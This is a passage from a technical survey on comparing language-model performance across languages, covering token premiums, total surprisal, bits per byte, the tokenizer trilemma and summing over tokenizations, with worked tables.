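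If the entropies are this close, entropy per token depends mostly on the number of tokens. Telugu takes 8.29 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, so by the LZMA estimate a Telugu token carries about 1.04 / 8.29 = 13% as much information as an English one. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the same Telugu text, with the same entropy, takes 1.93 times as many tokens as English, and the figure is 54%.

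### Meaning per word and per token

*Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (Sharma, 2026) tests whether a language that conveys a lot of meaning per word also conveys a lot per token. Sanskrit marks grammatical roles with word endings and joins words into long compounds. The same 1,012 sentences take 16,975 words in Sanskrit and 21,901 in English, so a Sanskrit word carries about 29% more of the message. But with current general-purpose tokenizers, the Sanskrit text takes 1.8 to 2.2 times as many tokens as the English, so each Sanskrit token carries about half as much of the message as an English one.

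Sharma then trained tokenizers on Sanskrit. On modern prose, one with a 64,000-token vocabulary used 11% fewer tokens for the Sanskrit text than OpenAI's tokenizer used for the English text. Most of Sanskrit's apparent advantage in meaning per token came from comparing a tokenizer fitted to this kind of text with one that wasn't. When Sharma trained an English tokenizer in the same way on the English side of the same corpus, the Sanskrit text took 3.5% more tokens than the English.

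Work on fair tokenization usually aims for equal meaning per token. *MAGNET* (2024) learns separately for each script where to split text, so that segments have similar granularity across languages. *TokEval* (2026), a collection of tokenizer tests, summarises inequality with a Gini coefficient of token counts per unit of text. Neither requires equal surprisal per token.

### Information per token, IP and the token premium

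From here on, "information per token" again means total surprisal divided by the number of tokens. For language L relative to English (E), with total surprisal S and n tokens, it is

(S_L / n_L) / (S_E / n_E) = (S_L / S_E) / (n_L / n_E) = 1 / (IP_L × token premium_L)

The first ratio, S_L / S_E, is 1 / IP, and the second, n_L / n_E, is the token premium. Information per token is therefore equal whenever the two ratios are equal, whether the translation takes 5% more bits and tokens or five times as many.

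In 2024, Tsvetkov and Kipnis published IP and token premiums for the same models and FLORES-200 sentences, but did not combine them. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages. These values are approximate because the published figures have only two decimal places and the IP values are probably averages over sentences rather than ratios of totals.

| Model | Language | IP | Token premium | Total bits relative to English | Information per token relative to English |
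|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Russian | 0.72 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 2B | Odia | 0.21 | 4.91 | 4.76 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2B | Chinese | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| Llama 2 7B | Turkish | 0.50 | 2.09 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 7B | Hindi | 0.46 | 4.53 | 2.17 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | Basque | 0.34 | 1.79 | 2.94 | 1.64 |

Russian has almost exactly the same information per token as English under Gemma 2B, yet it needs 39% more bits and 37% more tokens. Odia, a language of eastern India, is also within 3% of English but needs nearly five times as many bits and tokens. A test based on equal information per token would count both languages as fairly treated and Chinese as less equal than Odia, even though Chinese is much closer to English in both bits and tokens.

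### Why a high or low ratio is ambiguous

A ratio below 1 can mean that the model predicts the language well or that the tokenizer splits it into many fragments that are easy to predict. Hindi's ratio of 0.48 under Llama 2 7B is due to this splitting, since the Hindi text takes more than twice as many bits as the English but 4.5 times as many tokens. A ratio above 1 can mean that the model predicts the language badly, as with Basque, or that the tokenizer has long tokens for it. Chinese has a ratio above 1 under Gemma 2B mainly because it takes few extra tokens compared with English.

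The ratio can also move away from 1 when the model improves. If a developer halved the number of tokens that Turkish needs under Llama 2 7B without changing the total bits, Turkish speakers would pay half as much, but the ratio would rise from 0.96 to about 1.9. If the developer instead added Turkish training text until the model needed no more bits for Turkish than for English, the ratio would fall to 0.48. Doing both would return the ratio to 0.96, even though Turkish would need half as many bits and tokens as before, nearly as few as English.

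Dixit and Dixit call the effect of easy fragments on per-token averages a paradox. The low values for Russian in the BLOOM models are an example of this effect.

Other work finds the opposite pattern. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token while generating answers. Uncertainty was consistently low in languages with plenty of training data and much higher in those with little. The paper attributes this to models having to choose among more tokens that they rarely saw in training. This uncertainty differs from the surprisal of a given text, but the result is another reason not to assume that languages with little training data have low surprisal per token.

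In one set of results, near-equal information per token went with better answers. Across 24 languages, the ratio under Llama 2 7B has a correlation of about 0.87 with the MMLU scores that Tsvetkov and Kipnis list. Nearly all the languages with ratios below 0.7 have non-Latin scripts, which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into many tokens, and the model scored close to chance in most of them. Among the 15 languages with an IP above 0.6, the ratio's correlation with the scores drops to 0.53, while IP's is 0.76.

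The 24 languages also leave out those most likely to depart from the pattern. Basque, Estonian, Swahili, Haitian Creole and Quechua all use the Latin alphabet and have an IP of 0.40 or less, with ratios between about 1.35 and 1.76. A straight line through the 24 scores would predict 48% for Basque, well above the highest of those scores, 39% for Spanish. Such a high score for Basque is very unlikely, because the model scored between 25% and 28% in all nine languages with an IP below 0.5.

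### A model that has learned nothing

An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token then has a surprisal of log₂ V bits, whatever the language. Schaeffer and Koyejo use this case to show that average surprisal per token and BPB both depend on the tokenizer even when the model has learned nothing. They compare tokenizers on the same text, but the same formula can be used to compare languages under one tokenizer:

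S_L = n_L × log₂ V

IP_L = S_E / S_L = n_E / n_L = 1 / token premium_L

An untrained model has exactly equal information per token in all languages, and its IP is the inverse of the token premium. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports premiums of 4.46 for Hindi and 9.79 for Odia with Qwen3's tokenizer, so an untrained model with this tokenizer would have an IP of 0.22 for Hindi and 0.10 for Odia. It would pass the test of equal information per token even though it would be useless in every language.

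In the example from the first section, "The cat slept." has four tokens and 16 bits, and its translation has six tokens and 24 bits. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, an untrained model would need 16 bits per token, or 64 bits for the English sentence and 96 for the translation. Training has reduced both totals to a quarter, so information per token is still equal and the translation still needs 50% more bits.

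Equal information per token therefore means that training reduced the bits in both languages by the same proportion. Hindi would need 4.53 times as many bits as English under an untrained Llama 2, and it needs 2.17 times as many under the trained 7-billion-parameter model, so training removed a larger share of the bits from Hindi than from English. For Basque, the ratio rose from 1.79 to 2.94, so training removed a smaller share than it did from English.

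This is useful information about training, but it doesn't show that the model knows Hindi better than English. A Hindi text starts with many more bits, and the model can remove a lot of them without knowing any Hindi words, just by learning the predictable first bytes of Devanagari characters.

### Computation per bit

Equal information per token means that the model spends about the same computation on each bit, except for computation that grows faster than the length of the text. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) gives a reason to want this within a single text. A model normally spends as much computation on a predictable legal notice as on a serial number with the same number of tokens. If each token held the same amount of information, the notice would use fewer tokens, and the model would spend a larger share of its computation on the serial number, which is harder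 to predict.

The paper tests the idea by using a small model to compress text into blocks with the same number of bits, then training a larger model on the blocks. In the best version, each block holds up to 16 bits and becomes one token. Models trained on these tokens predicted text better than models that read bytes, given the same computation per byte, but worse than models with ordinary tokenizers and the same number of parameters. The paper suggests that ordinary tokenizers help because they nearly always split a word in the same way, while the compressed tokens for a word change with the context. Spreading information evenly across tokens therefore did not make up for the tokens being harder to learn from.

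The paper also acknowledges that more computation doesn't always make hard text easier to predict. No amount of computation will predict a random serial number. When one language takes more bits than another, the cause is often too little training data, and more computation per sentence can't supply the missing vocabulary.

Under Llama 2 7B, a Turkish sentence has about twice as many bits as the same sentence in English and gets about twice as much computation. The Turkish speaker has to pay and wait for the extra computation, even though an engineer might consider the allocation even because the harder text gets more. Hindi gets about twice as much computation per bit as English, and Basque about 40% less. Computation per bit doesn't measure fairness, because it would rank Hindi as favoured even though a Hindi speaker pays 4.5 times as much as an English speaker and the model needs more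 than twice as many bits.

### Training budgets

Equal information per token matters more directly when developers decide how much text to use from each language. Shani and colleagues argue that equal token budgets give languages unequal amounts of information, and recommend measuring training data by bytes, morphemes or information instead. If "information" means surprisal, however, equal information per token doesn't make equal token budgets fair, because that requires equal meaning per token. Under Llama 2 7B, Turkish and English have nearly equal surprisal per token, but a billion Turkish tokens cover less than half as much content as a billion English ones.

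*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) trained 39 models with different tokenizers, each on one or two languages. With the same number of training tokens, models with the fairer tokenizer processed 20% to 48% more text, depending on the language. Their average scores on seven benchmarks were also higher, with gains ranging from 2.3 points in English to 5.2 in German. Some of this improvement may come from the additional text, although the paper finds that better compression doesn't fully explain why the models also predicted text better.

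Limisiewicz and colleagues tested whether equal content per token is also efficient. They used models that read bytes and group them into longer units, which serve as tokens. The average length of these units can be set without changing the vocabulary, so for each language they looked for the length that gave the lowest BPB with a fixed amount of training computation. As a check, they made a version of English with a dummy byte after each real one, which doubles the number of bytes without adding information.

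The last two columns below are calculated from their results. Content per token is the optimal number of bytes per token divided by the number of bytes the language needs for the same content, both relative to English. Surprisal per token is BPB multiplied by bytes per token.

| Language | Bytes needed relative to English | Optimal bytes per token | Content per token relative to English | Surprisal per token relative to English |
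|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 3.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.2 | 4.16 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 5.11 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 4.58 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 5.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 8.09 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| English with dummy bytes | 2.0 | 6.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The optimal content per token is within about a quarter of the English value in every language. The version with dummy bytes should have scored 1.00 in both columns, so errors of about 5% are normal. Arabic, Russian and Hindi fall below English by more than that, and the difference is slightly larger for surprisal than for content. Efficient training therefore favours roughly equal content per token, but not exactly equal content or surprisal.

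Small departures from the optimal token length have little effect on BPB. The curve that Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted to their English results implies that halving the optimal length would raise BPB by about 0.015, or less than 2%. A Hindi premium of 4.46 is a much larger departure, because each Hindi token then carries 22% as much content as an English one, compared with 84% at the optimum. These results come from separate models for each language at a single budget, so the best compromise for a shared model could differ.

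### Uniform information density

The uniform information density hypothesis from linguistics does not directly support equal information per token across languages. According to the hypothesis, speakers tend to spread information evenly over an utterance because sudden peaks are hard for listeners to process. *A Cognitive Regularizer for Language Modeling* (2021) quotes a 2010 definition, which is about a speaker choosing between ways of expressing a message within the grammar of one language. For instance, an English speaker can say "I think that she left" or leave out "that". Including the word can spread the information more evenly if what follows is unexpected.

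*A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order* (2023) explains why an even spread of information would help. For a fixed amount of information, if the effort of processing a word rises faster than its surprisal, the total effort is lowest when every word has the same surprisal. Suppose the effort for each word is the square of its surprisal in bits. A 12-bit sentence with four words of 3 bits each takes 4 × 9 = 36 units of effort. If the words have 1, 5, 1 and 5 bits instead, it takes 52.

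This doesn't imply that languages should have equal averages. If another language expresses the same 12 bits in three words, an even spread gives 4 bits per word, compared with 3 in the first language, yet both fit the hypothesis perfectly. Conversely, two languages could have the same average even if one alternated between very easy and very hard words.

It is also unclear what should be uniform. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (2021) tested several versions of the hypothesis against reading times and judgements of how acceptable sentences sound. Information density may tend most strongly towards an average for the whole language, rather than for each phrase, sentence or document. That would be a reason to compare a sentence with others in its own language, but the average could still differ between languages.

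Tokens are a poor unit for such a test anyway. In *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who relate surprisal to human processing should define their own units, such as words, and treat tokenization as an implementation detail. A reader doesn't see where GPT-4's tokenizer splits a Hindi word, so a theory about readers gives no reason to equalise surprisal across the pieces.

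The finding that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second is closer to a comparison between languages. Sharma describes counting tokens per proposition as the same idea applied to a token budget. Speakers make up for fewer bits per syllable by talking faster, but nothing comparable happens with tokens. If a Hindi token carries a quarter as much of the message as an English one, the model doesn't generate Hindi tokens four times as fast, and the company doesn't charge a quarter of the price for them.

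## Whether a fairness score should be corrected for the tokenizer

Total surprisal leaves out the number of tokens, which determines what people pay and how long they wait. Some researchers consider this omission a strength because they want to know how well a model has learned each language. Others consider unequal token counts unfair in themselves. They disagree partly about what to measure and partly about whether anyone can evaluate a model separately from its tokenizer.

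### The two arguments

*Apples to Apples?* makes the case for correction. Its argument has three steps:

1. The way a tokenizer cuts text is an engineering choice.
2. A score for how well a model knows a language should reflect the quality of the model's predictions and not engineering choices.
3. The score should therefore not move when only the cutting changes.

The case against correction is mostly implicit in the work on cost by Petrov and colleagues and others:

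1. People use the model and the tokenizer together and can't exchange one of them.
2. The tokenizer affects the price, the waiting time and how much text fits into the context window.
3. A score that removes the tokenizer's effect therefore removes part of the disparity.

*Byte Language Models* proves that reversible tokenization preserves the total entropy of a text source, which supports correcting the score for the tokenizer. Splitting the text into smaller tokens only spreads the same information over more of them. If a score changes when a developer changes only the tokenizer, the language can't be the cause.

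The argument's weak point is its assumption that an engineering choice should not affect the score. Developers also choose how much Hindi text to train on, and nobody proposes correcting for that. The argument works better if it claims only that two systems with the same predictions should get the same score for their knowledge of a language.

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that Bangla, Hindi and Urdu take three to four times as many tokens as English. This difference affects users and should be reported, but it doesn't show that a measure of the model's knowledge should include token counts.

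In this invented example, a developer replaces a model's tokenizer and retrains the model on the same text. The English version of a passage has 100 bits and 25 tokens throughout. The table below shows the figures for its translation under the original system and under two possible outcomes of the change.

| | Total surprisal | Tokens | IP | Token premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 150 bits | 75 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
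| New tokenizer, same predictions | 150 bits | 30 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| New tokenizer, better predictions | 125 bits | 30 | 0.80 | 1.2 |

If the predictions stay the same, the model is no better at the language, but its speakers pay 60% less. IP correctly shows no change in the model's ability, and the token premium correctly shows a large drop in cost, so the two sides are measuring different things.

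If changing only the tokenizer improves the model's predictions, IP rises. "Correcting for the tokenizer" can therefore mean removing the token count from the score, or also removing the tokenizer's effect on learning. Using total surprisal removes only the token count. To remove the effect on learning as well, an evaluator would have to estimate how the model would have performed if it had been trained with a different tokenizer.

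Changing the tokenizer after training can't answer this, because the change itself can lower a model's scores. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave three open chat models questions in 27 languages, but split the prompts into tokens randomly instead of in the tokenizer's usual way. Average scores fell by 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. The models were more sensitive in languages whose words normally take more tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) had found models robust to such changes in English.

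The models in this experiment had not trained on the unusual segmentations, so the drop doesn't show what they would have learned with another tokenizer. There is also no neutral tokenizer to use as a standard, since even splitting text into single bytes leaves large gaps between languages.

### What the main papers measure

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when we look at what each paper counts.

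| Work | What it counts | How the tokenizer affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| *Apples to Apples?* | total bits for the same content | through the model's predictions |
| Tsvetkov and Kipnis | total bits relative to English | through the model's predictions |
| Shani and colleagues (recommendation) | bits per character, byte or morpheme | through the model's predictions |
| Petrov and colleagues; Serval | tokens for the same content | directly, with no role for predictions |
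| Hakimov and colleagues | game scores and cost, separately | through both |
| Schaeffer and Koyejo | bits and task scores for the same text under many tokenizers | it is the thing they vary |

The works in the first three rows all leave the tokenizer's effect on learning in place, and those on cost do not claim to measure knowledge. Petrov and colleagues could accept every result in *Apples to Apples?* and still call a premium of 3 unfair.

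*Apples to Apples?* accepts that total surprisal has confounds, but it goes too far in arguing that they reflect the complexity of languages and not arbitrary engineering choices. Schaeffer and Koyejo's work on BPB shows that engineering choices still matter.

### BPB before any training

BPB can depend on the tokenizer. The number of bytes in a text is the same for every tokenizer, but the total surprisal in the numerator can differ. Researchers often choose BPB because they consider it independent of the tokenizer, and Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight works that describe it as either tokenizer-independent or fair across tokenizers.

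They demonstrate this with untrained models. Every token then has log₂ V bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary, so a text with n tokens and b bytes has

BPB = (n / b) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which lowers n / b but raises the number of bits per token. The two effects don't cancel, as the table shows for byte-pair encoding on English web text. The middle row has the vocabulary size with the lowest BPB, and the average token lengths follow from the formula.

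| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Bytes per token | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 5.1 | 3.93 |

Until the vocabulary reaches about 24,000 tokens, merges shorten the text enough to offset the extra bits per token. After that, they mostly add rare words. The largest vocabulary has 43 times as many tokens as the best one. Its tokens are 13% longer on average but take 37% more bits each.

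None of these models has been trained, yet their scores range from 3.24 to 8 because their tokenizers differ. Byte-pair encoding learns which strings are common and gives them their own tokens, so even an untrained model gives common text a higher probability than rare text of the same length. A tokenizer that cut text into fixed blocks of k bytes would not favor common text. It would need 256ᵏ tokens to cover every possible block, so each block would take 8k bits, which is 8 bits per byte for every k.

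The best vocabulary size varies widely between languages, from 504 for Hindi to 26,977 for French and 117,360 for Russian. For Chinese, the BPB was still falling or flat at about a million tokens. An untrained Hindi model with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens has a BPB of 4.52, 75% higher than the minimum of 2.58.

The Hindi result probably comes from the GPT-2 rule that Schaeffer and Koyejo used to split text before merging. This rule separates Hindi vowel signs from the letters they belong to, so most merges can't extend across a word. Increasing the vocabulary from 504 to 262,144 tokens lengthens the average Hindi token only from 3.5 to 4.0 bytes, which is not much more than one character.

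These results mean that giving every tokenizer the same vocabulary size, as *Apples to Apples?* does, doesn't give languages equal starting points in comparisons that use a separate model for each language.

The tokenization algorithm also affects bits per byte. SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding, lets tokens extend across spaces, so a common phrase can become one token. Untrained models that use published SuperBPE and standard tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, differ by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text.

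For any one text, total surprisal is bits per byte (BPB) multiplied by a fixed number of bytes, so it depends on the tokenizer in the same way. But an untrained model is an extreme case. After training, the models for all but one of the tokenizers in Meister's collection reach a BPB below 0.75 on unseen text, so little of the original difference can remain. The experiment proves that BPB depends on the tokenizer, but it doesn't show how much of a gap between two trained models the tokenizer explains.

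Delétang and colleagues expected the shorter sequences and the larger vocabulary to balance each other, but their trained models' compression rate changed with vocabulary size. The tokenizer may have affected what these models learned as well as where they started.

### The tokenizer trilemma

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no other score can solve the problem completely. They consider three properties that an evaluator would want:

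- Only the truth scores best. With a given tokenizer, a model whose predictions match the real frequencies of texts has a better expected score than a model with any other predictions.
- Same predictions, same score. If two systems give every text the same probability, they get the same score, however they split the text.
- Untrained models tie. Models that have learned nothing get the same score with every tokenizer.

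The theorem states that no score has all three properties if two tokenizers lead untrained models to different predictions. (It assumes that the original text can be recovered exactly from the tokens.)

An invented language with only four texts (aa, ab, ba and bb) is enough to illustrate the proof. One tokenizer has the tokens *a* and *b*, so an untrained model gives each text a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A second tokenizer also has the token *ab*, so each of its three tokens has a probability of 1/3. The text ab then has a probability of 1/3, and the other texts have 1/9 each. These add up to only 2/3 because the model also gives probability to other token sequences. The proof rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the last column below.

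| Text | Untrained, tokens *a*, *b* | Untrained, tokens *a*, *b*, *ab* |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| aa | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| ba | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| bb | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Suppose that all four texts are equally common in reality. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The untrained two-token model happens to be exactly right.
2. A trained model with only the tokens *a* and *b* can copy the predictions in the last column. It starts with *a* two thirds of the time and follows *a* with *b* three quarters of the time, which gives ab a probability of 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. After a *b*, it gives both letters the same probability.
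3. If only the truth scores best, the untrained two-token model beats this copy.
4. If the same predictions get the same score, the copy ties with the untrained three-token model.
5. The untrained two-token model therefore beats the untrained three-token model, so untrained models don't tie.

The two-token model needs 2 bits per text, and the three-token model needs 2.19 on average. If ab made up half of all texts and the others a sixth each, the three-token model would average only 1.79 bits, fewer than the two-token model, so which tokenizer has the advantage depends on the mix of texts.

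Every score therefore lacks at least one of the properties.

| Score | Property it lacks |
|---|---|
| BPB | untrained models tie |
| Information per token | same predictions, same score; untrained models tie |
| BPB minus that of an untrained model | same predictions, same score |
| Unigram-normalized loss | same predictions, same score |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | only the truth scores best |

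Accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability, so many different predictions get the same score. In untrained models, it is also much less sensitive to the tokenizer than bits per byte (BPB). When Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models on the letters of MMLU's answer options, BPB varied between 4.34 and 10.00 depending on vocabulary size, while accuracy stayed at 23%.

For a measure of knowledge, giving untrained models equal scores seems the least important of the three properties. Evaluators rarely need to rank models that have learned nothing, but they do need systems with identical predictions to get identical scores. This supports using BPB to compare models in one language and total surprisal to compare languages. Equal scores for untrained models matter more to a researcher who wants to know how much a network learned beyond what its tokenizer provided.

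### Subtracting a starting point

The theorem compares tokenizers on the same texts, so it doesn't directly cover two languages that share a tokenizer. GPT-2 shows why an evaluator who subtracted each language's starting point in that case would still go wrong.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its loss before training is 15.6 bits per token. English sentences in FLORES-200 average about 25 tokens, which gives a loss of roughly 390 bits per sentence. Their Russian translations average about 110 tokens, which gives roughly 1,720 bits.

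| | Before training | After training | Bits removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 390 | 143 | 247 | 63% |
| Russian | 1,720 | 359 | 1,361 | 79% |

Both measures of improvement put Russian far ahead, although GPT-2 can't tell grammatical Russian from ungrammatical Russian. Ranking languages by the share removed is the same as ranking them by information per token, so this correction would bring back the bias that total surprisal avoids.

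Unigram-normalized loss uses a better starting point. A unigram model predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores the context. If u(t) is the frequency of token t, then

unigram-normalized loss = (1/n) × Σ [log₂ u(tᵢ) − log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)]

The loss is the model's information per token minus that of the unigram model, so it is usually negative, and lower is better. Schaeffer and Koyejo trace the idea to a 2020 paper by Roh and colleagues. In 2024, Tao and colleagues used the loss to predict the best vocabulary size for a model, and argued that differences in the loss come from the model's own ability.

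The sentence "The cat slept." shows why that isn't so. It has four tokens and 16 bits. If the unigram model needs 40 bits, the loss is (16 − 40) / 4 = −6. Suppose another tokenizer splits the sentence into eight tokens, the total stays at 16 bits, and the unigram model needs 48 bits. The loss is then (16 − 48) / 8 = −4. The second system looks worse although both give the sentence the same probability. The same point is visible if we rewrite the formula:

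unigram-normalized loss = (b / n) × (BPB of the model − BPB of the unigram model)

Changing the tokenizer changes the number of bytes per token, b / n, and the unigram model as well as the model's own BPB.

Tao and colleagues supported unigram-normalized loss by reporting its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character (BPC), which on a single text is BPB multiplied by a constant. But they pooled models with 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters. Larger models do better on both measures, which produces a high correlation even if the two measures rank vocabularies differently.

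Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published graph and grouped them by model size. The correlations within individual sizes ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. After they subtracted each size's average from both measures, the overall correlation was 0.057.

BPC was lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, for every model size, while unigram-normalized loss was lowest at a vocabulary between 10,240 and 48,128. Because the measures differ in this consistent way, their low correlation is unlikely to be explained entirely by scores within each group being too close to stand out from noise. The results don't show which measure is better for choosing a vocabulary, but a developer can't treat the two as interchangeable.

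### One segmentation out of many

Published totals are also usually upper bounds, because researchers score only the tokenizer's own segmentation, called the canonical one. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary with the tokens *a*, *ab*, *b*, *c*, *ca* and *cab*, in which the word "cab" has four segmentations. The probabilities below are invented.

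| Segmentation | Probability |
|---|---|
| cab | 60/1,024 |
| ca + b | 2/1,024 |
| c + ab | 1/1,024 |
| c + a + b | 1/1,024 |
| Sum | 64/1,024 |

The sum is 1/16, so the word's surprisal under this model is 4 bits. The canonical segmentation alone gives 4.09 bits, about 2% too many. If this error were larger in some languages than in others, it would distort comparisons of total surprisal.

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for summing a text's probability over all its possible segmentations, because this separates the quality of the model from that of the tokenizer. The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they estimated the sum from 128 segmentations of each document. They trained an English and a German model on news. Using the sum made almost no difference on similar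 news, but on less familiar text it lowered perplexity by up to 1.9% for English (scientific abstracts) and 0.9% for German (web pages).

Those percentages make the effect look larger than it is. Cao and Rimell compute perplexity per word, and the English figure falls from 179.2 to 175.9. In bits per word, that is a drop from 7.49 to 7.46, or about 0.4%. The German difference is about 0.2%.

Chirkova and colleagues measured the error in more languages, using the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM and sentences from FLORES-200. The table lists the languages by their share of BLOOM's training text, largest first.

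| Language | Excess bits from using one segmentation |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.46% |
| French | 0.10% |
| Spanish | 0.14% |
| Vietnamese | 0.10% |
| Indonesian | 0.34% |
| Basque | 1.31% |
| Urdu | 1.00% |

The error is largest for the two languages with the least training text, so it slightly exaggerates their disadvantage. How unusual the text is matters as much as its language. With GPT-2, the error was 0.45% on English Wikipedia but 1.99% on transcribed speeches. Long, rare words such as *temnospondyls* (a group of extinct amphibians) contribute most to the error, because the model spreads its probability more widely across different ways of splitting them.

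These errors are too small to account for large gaps. Llama 2 7B needs 2.94 times as many bits for Basque as for English, and an error of 1.31% would change that ratio by only about 0.04. The choice of translator can easily change a total by more than 1.31%.

However, the published figures may be too low. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* that importance sampling, the general method behind both sets of estimates, often greatly underestimates the sum. They tested a different version from that of Chirkova and colleagues, who found their own estimates accurate on sentences short enough for the sum to be computed exactly. Pohl and colleagues also find that most of the probability belongs to the canonical segmentation, and much of the rest to segmentations that differ from it by a single split.

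Other methods work through the text piece by piece. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all token sequences that cover the text so far, including those whose last token extends beyond it. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar approach but keeps only the most probable sequences to save time. It reports significantly lower BPB for the text itself than for its canonical segmentation.

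Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative correction in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. They point out that the training text never contains non-canonical segmentations, so any probability the model gives them is a mistake. They set that probability to zero and scale up the probabilities of the canonical segmentations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowers the average from 161.5 to 160.1 bits per text on one English test set and from 248.2 to 246.8 on another.

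Summing over segmentations lowers the total more for some languages than for others. Scaling up the probabilities of the canonical segmentations subtracts the same number of bits from every text in every language, so it never changes which of two translations has the lower total. A faster approximation in the same paper subtracts an amount that varies with the text. That paper tested only English, so there is no direct comparison of the two repairs across languages.

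Neither repair gives untrained models equal scores. In the language with four texts, the three-token model can also write *ab* as *a* followed by *b*. Counting both segmentations raises the share of *ab* from 1/2 to 4/7, which moves the model further from the equal probabilities of the two-token model. Summing over segmentations therefore doesn't separate the model from the tokenizer as completely as Cao and Rimell suggest.

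### What to report

To measure how well a model has learned a language, an evaluator should report the total surprisal of parallel text. An evaluator who reports IP should also give the model's English total, since IP can rise when the model gets worse at English. The report should include the tokenizer and vocabulary size, because they affect the total even when the text is the same. Summing over segmentations is worth the effort when the gap is only a few per cent or the text has many rare words. To show that the tokenizer itself caused a gap, an evaluator needs to compare models that differ only in their tokenizers.

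An evaluator doesn't need bit counts to compare how much speakers of different languages pay, how long they wait, and how much of a document fits into the context window. If all users have the same model at the same price per token, the token premium is enough to compare what they pay. To compare different services, the evaluator should report all three measures for the same document in each language.

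An assessment of the whole system should report prediction quality, token counts and task scores for each language as separate figures. For example, Llama 2 7B predicts Hindi better than Basque, but Hindi needs far more tokens for the same content. A developer who saw both figures would look first at the tokenizer for Hindi and at the training data for Basque.
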